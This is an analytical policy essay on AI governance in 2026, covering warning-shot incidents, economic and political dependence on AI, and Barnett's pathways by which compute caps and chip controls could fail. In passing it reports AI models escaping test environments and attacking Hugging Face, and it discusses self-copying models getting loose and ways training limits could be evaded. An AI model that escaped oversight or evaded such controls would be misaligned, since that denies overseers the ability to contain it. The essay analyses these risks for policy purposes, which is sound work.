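Recent AI incidents support Elmore's point that events need interpretation. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes several that drew little political response. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in a series of attacks. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic had also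 disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview escaped a test environment.

The Hugging Face attack drew more attention than earlier incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared a day after OpenAI's disclosure, and by August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and fifteen Republican state attorneys general had written to the company. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests, though only as a suspicion, that much of the difference came from how the incident was presented, because OpenAI itself announced that it was important. The attack was also more serious than some of the earlier ones, since OpenAI's model found and used a previously unknown software flaw. If the suspicion is correct, the companies with the most to lose from regulation have considerable influence over which incidents the public treats as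 warnings. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that influence.

A more pessimistic argument is that early accidents will not resemble the worst danger. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that humanity survives would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people would draw lessons about systems of that kind. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for instance, companies could reply that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

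They support this with the response to COVID-19. Many experts thought the virus might have escaped from a laboratory, yet most governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The deaths at the New Jersey refinery are an even better example, because they led to safer factories but did not stop cars from emitting lead.

The argument's weakest assumption is that no system between a clumsy one and an unstoppable one will provide a useful warning. A system might evade its developers for a few days without being able to defeat everyone else. The Hugging Face attack was roughly like this, and several of the bills that followed dealt with loss of control as well as hacking. How much more warning the world gets depends on how quickly capabilities improve, which nobody knows.

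A warning can also change policy without closely resembling the danger. AI Impacts gives the example of mad cow disease, which had very little to do with genetically modified crops but damaged trust in food regulation. European opposition to those crops then rose sharply between 1996 and 1999, and a moratorium followed. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the attacks of September 11, 2001 made it politically possible. Both examples suggest that a small AI disaster could lead to very strong rules if influential people already wanted them. They also show that a reaction can be strong even when it is aimed at the wrong target.

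## How dependence on AI changes what governments can do

When governments phased out CFCs, people kept their refrigerators because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the gases. AI has no obvious substitute, so restricting it could become much more expensive as more people and institutions rely on it. In late 2026 most American businesses still used little or no AI. But technology companies had taken on trillions of dollars of debts and commitments, partly to expand AI, and the Pentagon was in court with one of its suppliers after a dispute over how the military could use the technology. These forms of dependence would hinder different policies, and there is more evidence of an effect for some than for others.

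### Arthur's model of lock-in

A market can get stuck with the worse of two technologies even when every buyer chooses sensibly. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) showed how this happens in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which models two new technologies competing to replace an obsolete one. He assumed increasing returns, meaning each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For example, manufacturers may improve a popular technology faster because they learn from its users' experience.

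In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and each chooses whichever is worth more to them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example with numbers adapted from Arthur's. A buyer's favourite starts at 10 points and the other technology at 8, and every ten adoptions of a technology add one point to its value. At first everyone picks their favourite. But if A happens to get more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead outweighs the two-point preference of buyers who favour B. They then choose A too, and B never catches up. The tipping point is the strength of the preference divided by the value each adoption adds, in this case 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

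Which of several competing technologies wins depends on which buyers happened to arrive early (Arthur, 1989, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*). Someone who knows all the buyers' preferences can predict that one technology will take over, but not which, and the winner may be worse in the long run. After lock-in, a small tax or subsidy changes nobody's choice, while one large enough to work would eventually drive out the dominant technology. Arthur adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely, presumably because buyers avoid a technology they think others will reject.

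Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubted that bad outcomes of this kind often last. They argued in 1995 that the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first to win enough users, then make a profit later. Puffert replies that people often cannot tell in advance which technology will turn out better. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument also works better for products that inconvenience their buyers than for products that endanger everyone else. A hospital will pay for faster software, but it has little commercial reason to pay for a small reduction in a risk to the whole world.

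### An illustration with hospital software

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose hospitals can choose between two AI systems for planning treatment. The first to be released is worth 8 points to a hospital if no other hospital uses it. A safer system, released later, is worth 10 under the same condition. Each system gains one point for every ten hospitals that use it, because trained staff can move between those hospitals and other companies make equipment that works with the system.

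| Hospitals already using the first system | Value of the first system to the next hospital | Value of the safer system, with no users yet | Payment needed for the next hospital to choose the safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | None |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | Almost none |
| 40 | 12 | 10 | Just over 2 |
| 100 | 18 | 10 | Just over 8 |

The safer system wins without any help if it arrives before 20 hospitals have adopted the first one, but fails if it arrives after 100 have. All 100 would be better off switching together, because each would then have a system worth 20 points instead of 18. But a hospital that switched alone would drop to about 10, so none wants to go first. A law could make them all switch at once, but they would still have to retrain staff and replace equipment, and might well lobby against the law.

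Now suppose the safer system's developer makes it fully compatible with the first, so that it works with the same equipment and staff need no retraining. Every hospital that uses either system then adds to the value of both. With 100 hospitals on the first system, the safer one is worth 20 points even to a hospital that switches alone, compared with 18 for staying. Hospitals now have a reason to switch without a subsidy. A good substitute therefore lets users keep most of what they gained from the old technology's popularity.

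Lock-in to a single AI company seems fairly weak. In a conversation published as *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman said that competing chatbots all work well for him and that Claude will even help a customer move to ChatGPT. This ease of switching helps explain why the government could force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 without much disruption.

Dependence on AI in general is different, because the main alternative is for people to do the work themselves. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends Arthur's idea to the habit of handing tasks to AI. Each person may have good reasons to delegate a task and skip some of the checking, but if everyone does so, shared standards of accuracy decline. Hila thinks institutions can prevent this by setting norms for checking. The argument is theoretical and is not evidence that such a decline has happened.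 But if standards did decline, or if firms stopped training people to work without AI, a shutdown would become more expensive every year, even if the number of users stayed the same.

### Business and worker use

Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The lowest come from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses of all sizes whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The share is higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7 percent for those with at least 250 employees.

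*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Gallup figures in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) show that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent use it daily.

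Small businesses are adopting AI faster than they are building it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of businesses that had taken part in the bank's training programme and are probably more ambitious than most. The share using AI rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2026, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. They may also be growing more dependent on it. Among those that used AI, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 percent, and a firm would probably find that harder to give up than help with advertising copy.

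Wide use of AI could weaken policy because restrictions would hurt many employers and voters, who would complain to their representatives. Business groups already argue that restrictions would do harm. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, described in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*, 78 percent of the small businesses that used AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth. In a speech reproduced in the House Committee on Small Business' *Chairman Williams*, the committee's Republican chair, Roger Williams, called AI "indispensable" to small firms and said Biden's executive order had threatened to smother innovation before those firms could benefit. Yet the order's reporting duty applied only to developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters.

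Ordinary use of AI has given opponents of regulation a new argument, but there is little evidence that it has defeated a law that would otherwise have passed. The clearest case so far is Rand Paul's objection to the kill switch bill, when he asked whether doctors' software would need one. But that bill would have struggled anyway so close to an election. Illinois adopted mandatory audits in 2026, even though business use of AI was higher than ever.

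### Investment, debt and the stock market

Spending on AI has grown much faster than its use in most workplaces. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection that spending will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be larger relative to the economy than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications.

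The boom has added much less to GDP than these sums suggest, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) similarly finds that AI-related imports roughly offset the effect of AI investment on growth in that quarter.

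Politicians may have heard much larger numbers than Furman's. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI could be driving about a third of growth. This figure is not directly comparable with Furman's estimate, which measures AI's total effect on the size of the economy since mid-2024. But a president who believes that a third of growth depends on AI will be more reluctant to slow AI down.

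If the boom ended and AI companies' share prices lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to the model Furman used. That would be unpleasant but well short of a recession. He cautions that this is only one model.

The Bank of England is worried about how companies are paying for the AI boom. Its November report, covered in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, quote the Bank's description of the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, the chipmaker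 Nvidia financially backs other companies in the AI supply chain, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Trouble at one company could therefore spread to its suppliers and lenders. The Bank also warns that a severe market fall might force investors to sell government bonds.

A finance minister might oppose a strict AI law for fear of setting off such a crash. There is some evidence that this fear, or something close to it, already affects policy. Trump called the investment boom a "Golden Goose" when he rejected calls for a slowdown, and share prices slipped after Amodei's essay. But Trump had opposed AI regulation since his first week back in office, when the boom was much smaller. Moderate losses also seem manageable. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that doubts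 about AI and technology companies had lowered major share indices by 4 to 6 percent in three months, with limited effects on other markets.

A law that stopped companies from training more powerful models would take almost nothing away from current users, who could keep the models they have. But it could be very expensive for shareholders and lenders, because investors have paid for profits that AI companies have yet to earn, and many of those profits presumably depend on better models. If borrowing keeps growing, financial dependence on AI could become an obstacle to this kind of policy well before everyday use does.

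### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments depend on AI as customers too. Early in 2026 the American military was using Claude, and Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out.

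The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day. Newsweek reported that Maven, Palantir's military AI system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven was reportedly still using Claude. Amodei later said he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school.

The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that restricts a company's role in defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, which rested on a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence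 its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute shows that a state can punish a leading AI company even while relying on its product. This was easier because other companies were willing to supply the military. But the president wanted an immediate break and still gave the Pentagon six months, which suggests that even a replaceable model can be hard to remove quickly. The delay would presumably be longer if a law affected every supplier at once.

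Military dependence on AI could weaken AI policy by giving defence officials a reason to oppose anything that slows the most capable models or limits how the military uses them. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's restrictions and then punished the company, which could discourage other suppliers from setting their own. Examples of safety laws that failed because of military needs are harder to find. The government's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June suggest that security agencies sometimes want more control over AI companies. Their growing reliance on AI may therefore lead to rules that serve the state's purposes without restricting the state itself.

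### Political spending and threats to leave

A larger industry can also spend more on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. By Furman's figures, the United States spends about $100 million on data centres and their equipment every hour, so the industry could afford to spend much more on politics.

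The money could influence legislation without defeating any candidates, because legislators may avoid sponsoring a bill that would attract a rich opponent. Bills that nobody introduces leave no record, so this effect is almost impossible to measure. The visible evidence is mixed. Scott Wiener won a seat in the House after writing SB 1047. AI companies also disagree with one another. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

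Companies can also put pressure on governments by threatening to withdraw their services. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that large technology companies have done this repeatedly and expects AI companies to do it more. Europe is especially exposed because foreign companies develop most of the leading models. The threat is weak as long as a competitor would take the departing company's customers. It would be much stronger if all the leading companies objected to the same law, or if their own government backed them.

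### Could states come to need their citizens less?

Some writers fear a deeper kind of dependence, in which voters remain worried about AI but lose the power to make governments listen. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments that rely less on people may outcompete the rest. The economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human interests, and changes in one would speed up changes in the others.

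In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. Governments that get most of their income from oil often invest little in their citizens, because they do not depend on productive citizens for revenue. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies could get their income from AI and would have less reason to educate people or share power with them. Norway's example suggests a way to avoid this, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has used the money well. If Drago and Laine are right, it is important to establish rules and rights while people still have economic power.

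In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people react to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has already done, by forming movements, fighting over laws and sometimes reversing a trend. He therefore thinks major social conflict could come before the most advanced AI.

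This is a good objection to the idea that the decline is inevitable, but it is strongest in the early stages, because many forms of protest work only while people are still needed. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer can replace everyone with software. Kulveit and co-authors could accept that resistance is likely and still worry that it will come too late.

There is little sign yet that states need their citizens less. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), found only small and mixed effects on the labour market, although most of its analysis dates from June. Governments still raise much of their revenue by taxing people's work, and the November elections showed that voters can still remove a majority in Congress. The argument is therefore a forecast, and it cannot explain why ambitious AI bills failed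 between 2023 and 2026.

### When dependence leads to more rules

Governments closely regulate banks, airlines and electricity, which people rely on heavily. Dependence often creates demand for rules because more people suffer when something goes wrong. For example, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called in November for countries, including China, to cooperate in testing new AI models before and after release, as Milliken and Seers report. Some of the danger he had in mind comes from hackers, who would threaten banks even if the banks used no AI. But the Bank also warned financial firms against relying on a single provider of critical software.

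Rules for essential services usually aim to keep them running safely. A bank supervisor might require backup systems or outside tests, which could help prevent some catastrophes, but would probably resist an order to halt AI services altogether. Growing dependence on AI could therefore make it easier to pass requirements for testing and incident reports while making a shutdown harder.

The boom in data centre construction has led people to demand limits on it, whether or not they believe AI could cause human extinction. Most Americans oppose having a data centre built near them, and in November voters approved dozens of ballot measures restricting such projects. People who live nearby face noise and fear higher electricity bills, while most of the profits go elsewhere. Opposition grew as the industry did, whereas a simple theory of entrenchment predicts that it would shrink.

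CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' victories to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, but not to stop construction. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that a 10 percent annual fall in AI spending would take around 0.1 percent off GDP growth. Allison Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute think tank, was more concerned. "Our economy is leveraged on this idea that AI will make us rich," she told CBS News.

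Local restrictions on data centers do little to make AI models safer, because companies can build elsewhere and town councils are unlikely to test models for dangerous abilities. The restrictions might help advocates of stronger rules, since a company that faces public opposition to its permits has a reason to accept federal safety standards in exchange for permission to build. But politicians could satisfy angry voters with rules on electricity prices and noise, then regard the AI problem as solved.

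### Slow diffusion and the time it allows

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers the most optimistic view of entrenchment. It distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories similarly took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. If AI follows this pattern, governments will have years to see its effects and adapt.

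Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week could manage without it, and Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were not using it very intensively or at all. But the Census figure for all businesses rose by more than 40 percent in under a year. Software also needs no new factory buildings, so firms may be able to reorganise around AI faster than they did around electricity. CFG takes nearly the opposite view and warns that the chance to set up basic rules shrinks as companies deploy AI more widely. The adoption figures suggest that governments still had this chance with ordinary businesses in late 2026.

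Advocates of ambitious policy can accept only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the pair use slow diffusion to argue against drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for example through better cyber defences, and worry that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. These worries are serious objections to a badly designed licensing system, but they are less persuasive against requirements for testing or incident reports, which need not limit the number of developers.

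Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a dangerous model that hasn't yet reached customers. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A model that escapes during a test can do harm within days, even though a hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI.

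## Technical changes that would put restraint out of reach

A government could win public support for strict AI rules and still have no practical way to enforce them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, ten of them mainly technical. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the same nonprofit as Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks governments can still preserve that ability if they act soon.

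### The controls Barnett assumes

Barnett tests one system of controls that he and his colleagues had proposed earlier. Governments would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. To enforce the cap, they would move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that lets people train powerful models with less computing. Countries would verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

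*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a system ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training cap.

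The controls would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### The 15 pathways

| Group | What goes wrong | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
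| Chips | Governments cannot find the chips that already exist | Difficult |
| Chips | Governments cannot track newly made chips | Difficult |
| Chips | Someone defeats the monitoring inside data centres | Reversible |
| Training cap | Developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites | Difficult |
| Training cap | Training keeps getting more efficient | Almost impossible |
| Training cap | New kinds of AI need far less training, or models gain ability by running for longer | Almost impossible |
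| Training cap | Limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | The model's weights become public or someone steals them | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A model that can survive and copy itself without human help gets loose | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
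| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspections | Reversible |
| Politics | No country is willing to punish violations | Reversible |
| Politics | War breaks out, or more countries become AI powers | Difficult |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, without probabilities. Still, he seems right to rate none of the political problems as almost impossible to reverse, since voters can replace a government that refuses inspections, while nobody can make the world's researchers forget a better training method.

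One pathway can also lead to another. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to a developer training a catastrophically dangerous model. For instance, if governments lose track of enough chips, someone could use them for a secret training run.

He rates inspections as a reversible problem, citing the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons. That may look optimistic given how little the United States and China trust each other. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives another reason for some hope. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if it wins a race to superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival wins, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the government has a reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing would add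 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries could therefore prefer restraint as long as each can check on the other. Carlsmith warns that this fails if one government doesn't believe the danger is real.

### Why training is easier to restrict than use

A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. A government can find a building with 100,000 chips by its power consumption alone. Finding every small cluster would mean inspecting a large number of ordinary businesses and universities.

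Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because its developer could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training also creates many copies, since developers run parts of it in parallel and regularly save their progress. Even if the developer kept tamper-proof records, an employee might have extracted the weights from the hardware.

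If the weights become public, people could run the model on hardware that nobody monitors. A model that could also obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND on shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

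Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A system that automates AI research could therefore qualify even if it seemed harmless in ordinary use. His plan lets people keep using existing models because he assumes that none of them qualifies. That assumption is getting harder to check, since by September OpenAI was openly trying to build automated AI researchers.

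### How a training cap wears away

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ operations to train when governments adopt the cap, and efficiency keeps improving at a constant rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Total gain after three years | Operations then needed | Time on 16 H100s at half speed | When the model no longer needs approval |
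|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | After about 4 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10²¹ | 17 hours | After 2 years |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes | After just over 1 year |

Even at the slowest rate, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could train the model in under a month instead of two years. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal for a cap, would let an international agency modeled on the IAEA lower the limit as methods improve. But a lower cap does little about small clusters that nobody inspects. To restore the original two-year delay, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to less than one. Barnett thinks controls on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

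Developers might also evade the limit on cluster size by splitting a training run across many permitted clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a skilled group might hide its traffic.

The 60-fold figure is much less certain than the table suggests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the test scores of models from 2023 to 2025 with the computing power used to train them. It gets 60 by subjectively weighting different levels of ability, but the median is 16. The low estimate of 3 comes from older models and leaves out the later stages of training, which have become much more important. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who debated the method with the paper's author, agreed that 3 was too low.

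Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It warns that the data are poor, because companies often do not disclose how much computing power they used and some models do better on tests than in real work. A 1,000-fold gain in three years is close to a middle estimate, though the five-minute training run should not be taken literally.

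A cap might itself slow these gains, some of which would probably stop if developers could not train larger models. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in the main stage of training came from innovations that help more as models get larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research finding that the biggest advances took a lot of computing power to develop. Much of the improvement also seems to come from better training data, including material that large models produce to train smaller ones.

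This is a good reason to doubt that a cap would collapse as fast as the table implies. It offers less reassurance about delaying a cap, because efficiency keeps improving at full speed until governments adopt one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems can keep improving their own software on existing chips, hardware limits would no longer prevent very rapid progress.

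### No visible point of no return

Barnett thinks governments may not recognise the moment when restraint becomes impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before a developer trains it, or how to tell whether a system can start improving AI by itself. He therefore advises governments to act early rather than wait for a clear signal.

If nobody can see the point of no return, nobody can show that it still lies ahead, and this advice would have been just as good in 2023. The argument best supports measures that are cheap and easy to undo, which is also the kind of decision Collingridge recommended under uncertainty. It supports an immediate halt much less strongly, and Barnett does not ask for one in the paper.

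He recommends five kinds of preparation:

1. Governments should find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location. They should also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
2. They should use export controls to keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, where new chips are easy to count.
3. They should pay for or require technology that can tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, and that can withstand tampering by a foreign state.
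4. AI companies should have to report their models' abilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips. Whistleblower protection, outside audits and resident inspectors would help officials check these reports.
5. The United States and China should start exchanging information, for example on the location of major data centres.

### What governments have done so far

Reporting by AI companies has made the most progress, through the state laws and the EU's AI Act. But Trump's repeal of Biden's order ended the requirement to report very large computing clusters, and those reports would have helped officials find chips. The planned US–China incident channel is a small start on exchanging information.

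The most important recent step on chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19. American rules already limited the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

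The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. These records could later help governments find chips. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil generally need a licence too, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Malaysia also plans to make its data centres disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

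However, the rule would be a poor way to enforce the cap Barnett has in mind. It applies only above the computing power of about 750 H100s, and that many chips running at half speed could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold applies to one data centre or several linked data centres, so a customer might stay below it by renting from unconnected companies. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

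These gaps are unsurprising, since the rule is meant to keep American computing power from helping rival armies and intelligence services. It does not limit what American companies train at home. It may also work against one of Barnett's aims. Renting keeps chips in large data centres that governments can find, whereas Chinese companies that cannot rent American chips have more reason to smuggle them or help build a separate Chinese supply chain.

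In the same document, the bureau formally repealed an unenforced Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal removed an export control on model weights. Barnett considers the spread of a dangerous model's weights almost impossible to reverse, so this control was arguably more relevant to his worries than the limits on renting chips.

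The new rule's legal basis is uncertain for much the same reason as the Fable 5 order's, since the Commerce Department used to treat cloud computing as outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department's export-control bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government, because the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act.

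Other American decisions have helped chips to spread. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a change in January 2026 that let officials consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. After the government stopped enforcing the Biden-era rule in May 2025, it was also unclear for a year whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences. Officials clarified in May 2026 that they did, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had gone out in the meantime, and the guidance did not make data centres stop using them. This is a small example of Barnett's point about chips, since a government that quickly closes a loophole still cannot easily recover the chips already exported.

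### Halts, shorter pauses and weaker rules

In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the ability to stop AI development an "Off Switch" and hope that it will lead to an international halt, perhaps for decades. That goal helps explain why *The Closing Window* judges each development by whether it would undermine such a demanding system. A few thousand untracked chips might ruin a decades-long global ban but make little difference to a law that requires the largest American companies to test their next models.

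Barnett concedes that close monitoring of training may not be directly useful for rules based on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety policies. Most laws adopted so far, including those in California and New York, rely on such reports, so his argument gives little reason to think that the window for disclosure rules is closing. His argument is more relevant to licensing, but a licence could still restrain the few companies at the frontier after others had learned to copy last year's models.

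People who disagree with MIRI about a halt can still support preparing for one. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wrote in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that having the option to slow down would be "extremely valuable". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, also supports "building the brakes". He thinks a large group of countries could use controls on computing to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he doubts they could do so for decades. His main technical worry is algorithmic research, because a secret research team is much harder to detect than a data centre.

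He also worries about the surveillance needed to rule out such teams, which he calls much scarier than monitoring chips. An international body that could approve or forbid new models would hold great power, and it might have to see each country's most valuable secrets to judge whether a model was safe. If the United States expected those secrets to reach China, it would have a reason to stay out. Democracies could also lose their lead over authoritarian countries during a pause.

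Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could be misused for authoritarian purposes, and that it would delay useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than the agreement would. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it. If it is far off, the world would accept years of surveillance for a much less certain benefit.

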